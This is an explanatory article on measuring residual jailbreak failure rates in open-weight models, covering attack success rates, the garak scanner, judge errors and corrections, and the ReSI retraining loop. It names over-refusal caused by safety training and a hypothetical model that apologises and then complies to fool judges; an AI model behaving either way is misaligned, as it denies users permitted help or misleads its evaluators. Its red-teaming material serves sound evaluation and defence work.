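# Residual failure rates of open-weight models after scanning and safety post-training

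## What is a residual failure rate, and what does it depend on?

A residual failure rate is the failure rate that a stated test still finds in a model after a hardening cycle, which is one round of testing, training and retesting. Developers who publish language models usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or for working malicious code. To check how well that training worked, they run a program that sends the model hundreds or thousands of prompts written to provoke a harmful or insecure response, and counts how often one comes back. They can then train the model on the failures and run the test again.

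A residual failure rate depends on the test used to measure it. A model with a rate of 6% on one test can have a rate several times as high on another, equally reasonable test.

### Open weights and safety post-training

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to a prompt. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include more than the weights, such as the training data and code, although people often use it for open-weight models too.

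*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A company that hosts its own model can fix a weakness for every user at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Some copies will therefore probably keep the failures the model had at release. Users who retrain the weights for their own purposes can also unintentionally weaken the model's safety behaviour.

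Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to behave as an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI that was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The institute published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage of training, so outsiders can measure how the failure rate changes between stages.

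Safety post-training is any training after pretraining that teaches a model to avoid harmful or insecure responses. It comes in three main forms, which developers often use in sequence.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** gives the model prompts together with the responses it should produce, and the model learns to imitate them. For safety, developers mix harmful prompts paired with refusals into the ordinary examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusals often need to make up only about 5% of the examples to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.
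- **Preference optimisation** uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and shifts the model towards the better one. In the version called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns straight from the pairs, with no need for [a separate model that scores responses]. *RISA* (2026) contrasts this with the older method, which trains such a scoring model first.
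- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own responses and rewards the good ones, which makes similar responses more likely. In one scheme that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, describe, a response to a harmful request earns the reward if it is safe. A response to a harmless request that merely looks similar must be safe and also fully helpful.

The helpfulness condition guards against over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Without such a condition, a model could reach a failure rate of zero by refusing everything.

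### Scans and attack success rates

A scan is an automated test that sends a model many attack prompts and counts the failures in its responses. One widely used free scanner is garak. Its project page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, lists more than 190 probes, which send the prompts, and detectors, which check the responses for specific failures.

Security teams also use "scan" to mean checking a model's files for malicious code that could run when somebody loads them. This is worth doing, but it doesn't test the model's responses, and a model with clean files can still comply with most harmful requests. From here on, "scan" means a test of the model's behaviour.

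The usual result of a scan is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which a stated attack produces a failure according to a stated judge. The judge is the rule, classifier or language model that decides whether a response is a failure. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the per-attempt version as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(E) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x_i, M(x_i))$$

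Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ attack prompts, $M(x_i)$ is the model's response to it, and $E$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ASR therefore depends on the judge as well as the model.

### What the rate depends on

The prompts in that formula reflect both the attacker's goal and the attack method. With these treated separately, the residual failure rate depends on five things: the exact model and its settings, the set of harmful goals, the attack method and its budget, the judge, and the unit counted.

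A residual failure rate applies to a particular checkpoint of a model. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. Supervised fine-tuning of the version meant for ordinary chat reduced this to 3.0%. Preference optimisation then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of the increase, leaving the final model at 3.9%.

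A model's residual failure rate can change with its settings, even when the weights stay the same. Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba, has a switch that makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers with the switch on at all four sizes they tried. The rate rose most at 1.7 billion parameters, from 31.7% to 40.8%, and least at 8 billion, from 18.3% to 20.0%.

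The harmful goals are what an attacker wants from the model, such as a phishing page. Test sets vary in how harmful these goals really are. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier evaluation. Models in that evaluation had complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts without being attacked. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged that only one clearly called for a response that OpenAI's usage policy forbids. A model that answers prompts without a clear violation has arguably done nothing wrong, yet each answer raises its attack success rate. Hardening a model on such prompts could therefore lower the rate partly by teaching it to over-refuse.

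The attack can matter more than anything else on the list. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight open-weight models. It sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also ran 499 conversations, typically five to ten turns long, in which an attacking model adapted each message to the previous response. Single prompts succeeded 13% of the time on average and conversations 64%. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 12.7% and 86.2%. The order of the models also changed. Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT had the fifth-lowest rate on single prompts but the lowest in conversations. The description should also include the attack's budget (how many attempts, turns or hours of computing it may use), because a larger budget gives the attacker more chances.

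What counts as a failure depends on the judge, and people can reasonably disagree about the standard. For example, a model may reason through a harmful task in detail and then refuse in its final answer. Latif and colleagues score only the final answer in one measure and also count harmful reasoning in another. There is a good case for using the stricter measure for open-weight models, because the user can usually read the reasoning. Judges also make mistakes, which can change a score even when the model has not changed.

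### Counting attempts and counting goals

The choice of unit can turn a small failure rate into a large one. In an invented scan with ten harmful goals, the tester sends one prompt for each goal and draws five responses to each prompt, which is garak's default, making 50 responses. Before hardening, six responses are failures, two on one goal and one on each of four others. After hardening, three are failures, each on a different goal.

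| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that fail | 6 of 50 (12%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Goals with at least one failure | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Both rows describe the same responses. The first row shows how often a single try works, and the second shows how many of these goals an attacker can reach in five tries. If all three remaining failures had fallen on one goal, the per-attempt rate would still be 6%, but the per-goal rate would be 10%. The example uses small numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and chance alone could explain a change this small in 50 responses.

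The chance of seeing a failure rises with the number of attempts. If each response to a prompt fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $K$ responses is $1-(1-p)^K$. If $p$ is 6% for every goal, that chance is 27% after five attempts and 95% after fifty. At the 12% rate before hardening, it would have been 99.8% after fifty. Hardening that halves the per-attempt rate may therefore do very little against someone willing to ask fifty times.

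Some published comparisons are misleading because they draw more responses for one attack than for another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% success for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method. The study drew 392 responses per goal for its own attack and used a classifier to pick the most promising one, but drew only one response per goal for the rival. With 392 draws, a prompt that makes the model fail just 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one failure, so the comparison gives little reason to think the new attack was better. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the 160 prompts mentioned above to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output set high. Repeating the prompts met 83% of the goals without any other attack.

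Real goals do not all share the same $p$, so the share of goals with at least one failure rises more slowly as samples are added. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to several open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered once, always choosing the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. If every request had had a 0.3% chance of drawing a harmful answer, 10,000 samples would have produced at least one for essentially all of them. Most requests must have had a much lower probability than that, and a few a much higher one.

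### Points, proportions and what is left

In the invented scan, the per-attempt failure rate fell from 12% to 6%. This can be reported as a drop of six percentage points, a relative reduction of 50%, or a residual rate of 6%. Press releases tend to use the relative reduction, which doesn't show how much failure is left, since falls from 80% to 40% and from 2% to 1% are also reductions of 50%. The change looks smaller when measured by successes, because the share of safe responses rose from 88% to 94%, a relative improvement of about 7%. When the same responses are counted per goal, the failure rate fell from 50% to 30%, a drop of 20 points and a relative reduction of 40%.

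Someone deciding whether to adopt a hardened model needs to know its residual failure rate at least as much as the size of the improvement. For example, Zheng and colleagues hardened four models and then tested them with a multi-turn attack that was not used in the training. The average attack success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, a large improvement of almost 55 points, or 63% in relative terms. However, the attack still succeeded nearly a third of the time on average, and 43% of the time on the worst of the four models.

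### Scan prompts and ordinary use

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users get harmful responses, because scans use prompts written or selected to cause failure, and most people's messages are nothing like them. To estimate the rate for ordinary users, a developer would also have to know how common such prompts are in real use. Suppose one message in 10,000 resembles the prompts in a scan, 6% of those produce a failure, and other messages never do. The overall rate is then six failures per million messages. Any one user would be very unlikely to see a failure, but a service handling a million messages a day would still have about six a day.

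A determined attacker's prompts look much more like the scan's, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying with no provider to notice or cut off access. For this threat, a per-goal rate that allows many attempts is the better measure, and six per million would be badly misleading.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from actual conversations with a deployed system when the aim is to learn about typical use. A company that hosts its own model can take these from its logs, but the developer of an open-weight model mostly cannot because, as Tse and colleagues note, it can no longer see how people use the weights once they are public. The developer can measure how often the model fails during a scan, but has to guess how often users send the model prompts like those in the scan.

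## How does a scanner arrive at its score, and how often does its judge err?

Scanners calculate failure rates by counting a judge's verdicts. NVIDIA's scanner garak is a useful example because its documentation describes each step, including how garak turns thousands of verdicts into a single grade.

### From a prompt to a pass rate

Each garak probe tests for one kind of failure, such as writing malware or leaking private data. A detector, garak's name for a judge, labels each response a "hit" if it shows the failure and a "pass" if it doesn't. According to NVIDIA's project page, garak prints a row for each probe and detector pair, showing how many responses passed out of the total.

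At garak's default of five responses per prompt, a probe with 100 prompts produces 500 responses. If the detector labels 300 of them hits, garak reports 200/500, a pass rate of 40% and an ASR of 60%. According to garak's *Reporting* page, the total excludes any response that the detector could not score. Garak also prints hit@k, the chance that a prompt produces at least one hit in k attempts, averaged over the prompts. If each prompt represents one goal, this is a per-goal rate.

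Erez and colleagues found that 82% of the detectors in garak version 0.13.2 use rules, such as a search for fixed words or patterns, and that the other 18% use a model. One rule-based detector looks for a marker that the model is instructed to print in the attack prompt. Others look for stock refusal phrases and count a response without one as a failure. Rules like these take very little compute and always give the same verdict on the same text, but the detectors that look for refusal phrases count a refusal as a failure if its wording isn't on their list.

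### Comparison with other models

Probes vary a lot in difficulty, so a pass rate of 40% may be poor on one and impressive on another. Garak therefore compares the model with a reference set of other models, which garak's *Calibration* page calls a "bag". For each pairing of probe and detector, garak takes the mean and standard deviation of the reference models' pass rates and computes

$$Z = \frac{\text{pass rate} - \text{reference mean}}{\text{reference standard deviation}}$$

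A Z-score of 0 is average, and +1 means one standard deviation better than average. Suppose the reference models pass this probe 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The model with a 40% pass rate has a Z-score of (40 − 25)/10 = +1.5. On Garak's scale, anything over +1 is much better than average, yet this model fails 60% of the attempts. A model that passes 94% of the time can also score badly. If the reference mean is 98% and the standard deviation is 2 points, its Z-score is −2.

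Garak's maintainers want the reference models to be recent and to range from about a billion parameters to more than 100 billion. They take at most two from any provider and prefer open-weight models, which are the easiest to scan. They also keep the set small to limit the cost of scanning, so the standard deviation of its pass rates is a rough estimate. If every reference model had the same pass rate, the standard deviation would be zero and the formula would divide by zero, so garak sets a minimum value for it.

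When the maintainers update the reference set, a model's Z-score can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose newer models pass the example probe 45% of the time on average, with the same standard deviation. The model with the 40% pass rate then drops from +1.5 to −0.5. If its developer had meanwhile hardened it to a 50% pass rate, its Z-score would still fall, to +0.5, despite the improvement of ten percentage points. A Z-score is useful for choosing between models, but the change in pass rate is a better measure of how much failure a hardening cycle removed.

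### Combining the results into one number

A full scan produces a long list of pass rates and Z-scores. Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* page describes how to reduce the list to one number between 1.0 and 5.0, where higher is better. Garak grades every pass rate and every Z-score from 1 to 5. For each pairing of probe and detector, it keeps the lower of the two grades, so a good Z-score cannot offset a poor pass rate. It then ignores all but the two most important tiers of probes, takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each, and gives the first tier twice the weight of the second.

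The harmonic mean gives extra weight to low grades. Suppose a model has grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 in the first tier and 4 and 4 in the second. The harmonic means are 2.5 and 4, and the combined score is (2 × 2.5 + 4)/3 = 3.0. Ordinary averages would have given 4.0. If hardening raises the worst grade from 1 to 2, the combined score rises to 3.8. But if hardening halves the failure rate on several other probes without changing their grades, the score stays the same. This is sensible for a security warning, where one serious weakness should be hard to miss, but nobody can work out a residual failure rate from the score. The documentation warns against relying on the score without reading the full results.

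The score also depends on the version of garak. A newer version will most likely give the same model a lower score with the same settings, as the maintainers intend. Garak prints a checksum with the score, and scores with different checksums are not comparable. For a before-and-after comparison, a developer should run the same version with the same settings on both checkpoints and compare pass rates probe by probe.

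### How accurate are the verdicts?

The detectors' mistakes affect all of these numbers. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four scanners and found error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks, with garak's the highest.

In March 2026 Erez and colleagues tested garak's detectors on a larger scale. They ran 25 attack categories three times against each of three models (Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) and collected about 23,000 responses. They judged the responses with both garak's default detectors and a language model, Grok-4.1, given general instructions. The detectors and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In one category of misinformation probes they disagreed 97% of the time.

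Disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, so Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in those 22 categories without access to the earlier verdicts. Averaged over the categories, the default detectors matched its labels 72% of the time and Grok matched them 89%. On the malware probes, agreement rose from 21% with the default detectors to 95% with Grok, but in four categories the default detectors did better. Replacing only the few worst detectors raised the average to about 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Replacing 17 of the 22 gave the best result, just under 90%.

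These accuracies are uncertain because the reference labels also came from a model, GPT-5.2. One of the researchers labelled 200 of the responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. An error rate of around 7% in the reference labels is more than half the 11% that the study reports for Grok. Grok and GPT-5.2 may also make some of the same mistakes, which would make Grok seem more accurate than it is. Grok's advantage over garak's default detectors is probably too large for these labelling errors to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

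Erez and colleagues also report that the attack success rate can vary by up to ±33 percentage points depending on the judge. They get this figure from the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagree, so it is a worst case. The rate would be off by the full amount only if every disagreement went the same way. In practice, the harmless responses a judge wrongly flags offset some of the failures it misses.

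### Two kinds of error

A judge can miss a real failure or flag an acceptable response. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses it flags, and its specificity is 100% minus this rate.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 responses, each labeled by three people. One judge was a classifier trained for this task by the makers of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The other three were small general-purpose language models prompted to grade the responses. The human annotators labeled 45.3% of the responses harmful by majority vote. Gao reports each judge's sensitivity (which the paper calls recall) and its precision, the share of flagged responses that are failures. The other columns below are calculated from these figures.

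| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | ASR on the same responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16.0% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 12.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

So a developer could report an ASR of 53% or 3% for the same responses. The three general-purpose models are much weaker than those Erez and colleagues used, and Gao did not tune their instructions. Their low sensitivities therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence against language-model judges in general, but they do show the risk of choosing a small model because it is cheap to run and never checking it.

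Gao also added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses and changed nothing else. The small models then switched their label from harmful to safe in 39% to 88% of cases, but the HarmBench classifier did so in only 0.4%. This weakness is especially worrying after hardening, because a model trained on many refusals could learn to open with an apology and then answer anyway, and such a judge would record an improvement.

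According to its *Detector Quality Metrics* page, garak ranks detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and rates anything above 0.8 "excellent". People supplied some of the labels for this test and language models supplied the rest, and some detectors have no rating yet. F1 is the wrong measure when few failures remain. The HarmBench classifier's F1 in Gao's test was 0.899, which garak would rate "excellent", but with a false-positive rate of 16% it would report an ASR of about 16% for a model that never failed. Specificity, which garak's metrics file lists as "pass_recall", is more informative here.

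### Judges at low failure rates

Nearly half of Gao's responses were harmful, far more than a scan of a well-hardened model produces. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested eight judges at more realistic rates. They ran one automated attack on two older Llama models and labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. By those labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3. Depending on the judge, the rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

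The judges agreed unanimously on 89% of the responses, nearly all of them safe, but 39 of the 48 real failures were among the 112 responses on which they split. The choice of judge also affected the comparison between the models. The human labels and six of the judges showed little difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3, but the HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 more than twice Llama-3's failure rate, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave the reverse.

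The moderation tool gave an ASR of 5.6% over both models, close to the 4.6% from the human labels, but only 13 of the 58 responses it flagged were real failures. At least 32 of the others were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. A developer who trained the model on all 58 as failures would mostly be correcting responses that needed no correction.

Some of the disagreement comes from different standards. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates stealing underwear, some judges flagged the violence and others treated it as a joke. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and its ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as failures but 1.3% when only a 5 did. The human labels also depend on one person's reading of a written standard. Still, flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb is a mistake under any sensible standard.

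*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches the bleaker conclusion that judges do little better than chance. It compares four judges with human labels on responses to five kinds of attack, and their overall accuracy is mostly between 50% and 60%. However, the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, and balanced the sample so that half were harmful. This leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of a scan and are easy to judge, so the result does not mean that half of a scan's verdicts are wrong. It does suggest that a second judge may not help much to tell which of the first judge's flags are correct. A majority vote is not a safe remedy either, because the four judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still wrong.

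Counting per goal makes false positives worse, because a single one is enough to mark a goal as reached. If a model never fails but its judge has a false-positive rate of 2%, and the errors are independent, 9.6% of goals will appear to have been reached after five responses each, and 64% after fifty. Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misclassifies one refusal may misclassify similar ones, so the true inflation should be smaller. *A Coin Flip for Safety* still found this problem with an attack that samples many responses and keeps the one most likely to be harmful. On one small model, this attack had the highest ASR of any attack before correction for false positives and the lowest afterward.

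### Correcting the rate

A developer who knows how often the judge errs can work back from the observed rate to the true one. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $Se$ the judge's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The judge flags a share $Se$ of the real failures and a share $1-Sp$ of the acceptable responses, so the observed rate $p$ should on average be

$$p = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta) = (Se+Sp-1)\,\theta + (1-Sp)$$

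Subtracting $1-Sp$ from both sides and dividing by $Se+Sp-1$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges.

The first equation gives these results for a judge that is better than any in Gao's test, with a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

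| True failure rate | Observed rate | Share of flagged responses that are false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 16% |
| 5% | 6.8% | 28% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 67% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |

When the true failure rate is 50%, the judge's two kinds of error almost cancel. At 1%, the observed rate is about three times the true rate, because 99% of the responses are acceptable and the judge wrongly flags 2% of those. Judge error therefore matters more as hardening succeeds. If another cycle halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the observed rate would fall by only about a quarter, from 3.9% to 3.0%, and two-thirds of the responses flagged for the next round of training would be acceptable.

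Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. This works reasonably well on the responses used to measure the precision, but precision falls when failures become rarer. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5% when 45% of the responses were harmful. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, it would flag about 20% of responses from a model with a true failure rate of 5%. Multiplying by the old precision gives 17%, more than three times the true rate, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 5%. Lee and colleagues confirm in simulations that when the true rate changes but sensitivity and specificity do not, the formula stays accurate and precision-based corrections become biased. The formula is therefore the better choice for a hardening cycle, which is meant to change the true rate.

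Neither correction helps much when an insensitive judge finds a failure rate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of problem and reported no failures in one batch of conversations. If such a judge has no false positives, the formula estimates a true rate of 0% from an observed 0%, whatever the judge's sensitivity. But a judge that misses four failures in five would flag nothing in about a third of batches with five failures. A clean scan is therefore good evidence only if someone has shown that the judge recognises failures.

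### When the correction fails

The formula needs good estimates of the judge's error rates, and these are hardest to get where they matter most. Suppose a scan gives an observed rate of 3%, and the developer has checked the judge on 100 acceptable responses and found two false positives. With a false-positive rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 97%, the corrected rate is about 1%. But two errors in 100 could easily come from a judge whose real false-positive rate is 1% or 3%, and the corrected rate would then be 2% or zero. (Confidence intervals for failure rates come later. Garak's intervals allow for detector errors when it has figures for them, and otherwise assume a perfect detector.)

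A poor judge makes this worse, because the formula divides by $Se+Sp-1$. This divisor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable responses equally often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking it before trusting any corrected result. For Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's test, the divisor is about 0.05, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly 20 points in the corrected rate.

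A judge's sensitivity and specificity can vary from one test to another. HarmBench's classifier caught 97.4% of the failures in Gao's test but only 27 of 48 (56%) in the test by Wan and colleagues, and its false-positive rate was 16% in the first test and 0.6% in the second. The responses were different, and the human annotators may have applied different standards. Using the error rates from Gao's test to correct the 3.2% failure rate observed in the other test would give a true failure rate of about −16%. A negative rate is clearly wrong, but an error in the other direction could easily produce a plausible number.

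A judge that is accurate on one test set can be unreliable on other kinds of responses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used a judge that had correctly classified 98% of 120 test responses as refusals or compliance. On answers to harmless requests, the same judge's agreement with human labels was only 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge written for that task reached 0.81.

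A judge's error rates can also differ between two models in the same comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail 50% of the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive refusals for harmful compliance but rarely made this mistake with other models. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a judge wrongly labeled some answers as refusals, which distorted the results mainly for two of 26 models, both of which tended to give long, hedged, off-topic answers. Correcting the labels cut the effect under study from 20.5% to 1.9% in one model and from 27.3% to 11.6% in the other.

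A judge's error rates can also change after a model is hardened, because safety training often changes how the model refuses. Suppose hardening cuts the true failure rate to 5%, but the model now explains in each refusal why the request was dangerous, and this raises the judge's false-positive rate from 2% to 6%. The observed failure rate is then 10.6%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 9%, nearly twice the true figure. The error could also favour the developer. If the remaining failures mostly begin with an apology, and the judge's sensitivity drops from 97% to 60% while its false-positive rate stays at 2%, the corrected rate would be about 3%, although the true rate is still 5%.

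Fiedler shows that such differences can reverse a comparison. In one test, judges marked two models' answers to biology exam questions, and $Se+Sp-1$ was far lower for one model than for the other. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher, with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in $Se+Sp-1$ between models, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

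It is unclear how large these shifts usually are in a hardening cycle. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the topic, but it did not test models before and after defensive training. It mentions one defence that trains a model to produce meaningless text in place of harmful content. Such text could well cause errors in a judge previously exposed only to ordinary refusals.

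People can correct for this by labelling a sample of responses from both checkpoints and estimating the judge's error rates separately for each. Lee and colleagues derive how to divide the labelling between acceptable responses and failures to get the most precise result. For an observed rate of 3% and the judge in the table above, the best division is about 26 acceptable responses for every failure, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate.

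When few failures remain, it may be simpler to read every flagged response. In a scan of 5,000 responses with a true failure rate of 1%, that judge would flag about 148, of which 48 or 49 would be real failures. One person could check them in a day or so and remove the false positives without any formula. Finding the one or two failures that the judge missed is much harder, because they are among the roughly 4,850 responses it didn't flag.

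## How does a cycle of scanning and retraining work, and what does it cost?

The difficult part of a hardening cycle is deciding whether to keep the retrained model, because training that lowers the failure rate can also make a model refuse harmless requests, weaken its other abilities or undo a fix from an earlier cycle.

ReSI (recursive safety improvement) automates the training and the decision. Zheng and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and four universities, released it in October 2026. They used it on Qwen3.6-27B, Ministral-3-14B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the laboratory's own Safin-1.

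### The loop step by step

$M_0$ is the model before any hardening, and $M_t$ is the model at the start of a later round. With ReSI's default settings, a round goes as follows.

1. Three automated attack methods turn harmful requests into attack prompts and send them to $M_t$. The requests come from WildJailbreak, a large public collection of prompts written to get around safety training. GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 5, and ReSI keeps the prompts whose responses score 5, meaning that the model did everything the attacker asked.
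2. ReSI tries out training recipes cheaply. It pairs each attack method with each of three training methods and briefly trains a copy of $M_t$ on 512 successful attacks for each pair. It then measures how far the attack success rate falls on 128 requests kept out of training.
3. The two best recipes go on to full-scale training, with every successful attack from their source. If the result falls short, ReSI can revise the recipe and retrain up to three times.
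4. Each fully trained candidate has to pass a gate, a fixed set of conditions on safety and helpfulness. Among those that pass, the candidate with the largest fall in ASR becomes $M_{t+1}$.
5. ReSI attacks the new model and starts again. It stops when no candidate passes or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, and it keeps the last accepted model.

One training method is supervised fine-tuning on suitable responses to harmful and harmless requests. Another teaches the model to criticise its own responses and then label them safe or unsafe. The third is reinforcement learning, which can also start from a model trained with either of the other two methods.

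GPT-4o selects the failures, suggests recipes and revisions, and scores the results, although an ordinary program applies the gate's thresholds. If GPT-4o consistently overlooks one kind of failure, those attacks won't enter the training data or count against a candidate. Responses that score 4 don't count either, even though the judge's instructions define them as containing explicitly prohibited content.

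Reinforcement learning can use only some of the failures, because it learns from differences between responses to the same prompt. ReSI samples eight responses to each prompt and drops the prompt if all eight earn the reward or none does. This excludes prompts that make the model fail every time, though such prompts may be rare in models that already have some safety training. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) drew 64 responses from Llama-3-8B to each of 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts. Only five prompts produced a failure every time, and 2,607 never did.

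Qwen and Ministral each went through two accepted rounds, DeepSeek three and Safin one. All four searches ended because no further candidate passed, but the models could still have failures at that point. Once a model fails on fewer than 5% of the WildJailbreak requests, ReSI measures improvement on 50 prompts from H-CoT, an attack that exploits a model's written reasoning. DeepSeek's final model failed on none of the 50, so another candidate had almost no room to show an improvement. A multi-turn attack still succeeded against DeepSeek's final model on more than a third of goals.

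### Three conditions for accepting an update

A candidate $M'$ passes the gate if it meets all three of these conditions:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(M_t) - \mathrm{ASR}(M') > 0$$

$$\mathrm{BC}(M') \ge \mathrm{BC}(M_0) - \epsilon$$

$$\mathrm{IF}(M') \ge \mathrm{IF}(M_0) - \epsilon$$

Benign compliance (BC) is the share of harmless requests that the model answers in full. Instruction following (IF) is the share of instructions it carries out correctly on a test that a program can check. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is three percentage points by default.

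The candidate must fail less often than the current model. It must also answer harmless requests and follow instructions almost as well as the initial model did before any hardening.

By default, ReSI checks the second condition on 50 harmless requests. Each request is worth two points, so a candidate can still pass after losing one request but not after losing two. With so few requests, chance could easily decide a close case.

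In Qwen's second round, supervised fine-tuning on 4,092 examples produced a candidate that followed 92% of the test prompts correctly, compared with 98% for the initial model. This six-point drop was too large to pass the gate. ReSI then trained the candidate further with reinforcement learning. After 20 steps, the score was back up to 96%, within the tolerance, and failures on the H-CoT prompts had dropped from 26% to 4%, and ReSI accepted this version.

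Other automated systems use different acceptance criteria. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) aims for a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on capability tests, and then to minimize over-refusal. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) rejects a model only if its 95% confidence interval on some capability test lies entirely below the original model's. This rule is less likely to reject a good update because of a few unlucky answers, but short tests have wide intervals, so it can accept a model with a real loss.

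### What goes into the training data

A model trained only on attacks can learn to refuse anything that looks like one. Gupta and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the attack prompts that succeeded most often, each paired with one of the model's own safe responses. In a second version, they alternated these with an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as long role-play set-ups that end with an innocent request.

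| Training of Llama-3-8B | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless prompts that resemble attacks | Refusal of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Attacks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Attacks and harmless prompts, 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Training on attacks alone removed about four-fifths of the failures, but the model then refused nearly a third of ordinary harmless prompts. Adding harmless examples reversed more than half of the increase in refusals but raised the attack success rate by three percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, with no attacks, barely changed how often the model refused such prompts, so the attack data was the main cause of the increase.

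ReSI uses A3's pairing method, which replaces the harmful part of a request and keeps the rest. For example, an elaborate role-play prompt that ends by asking for a phishing email might become the same role-play with a request for a birthday invitation. Training pairs the harmful version with a refusal and the harmless version with a helpful answer, so the role-play no longer predicts which response is right. If a ReSI candidate fails the benign-compliance condition, the first remedy is to add such pairs or to sample the harmless versions more often.

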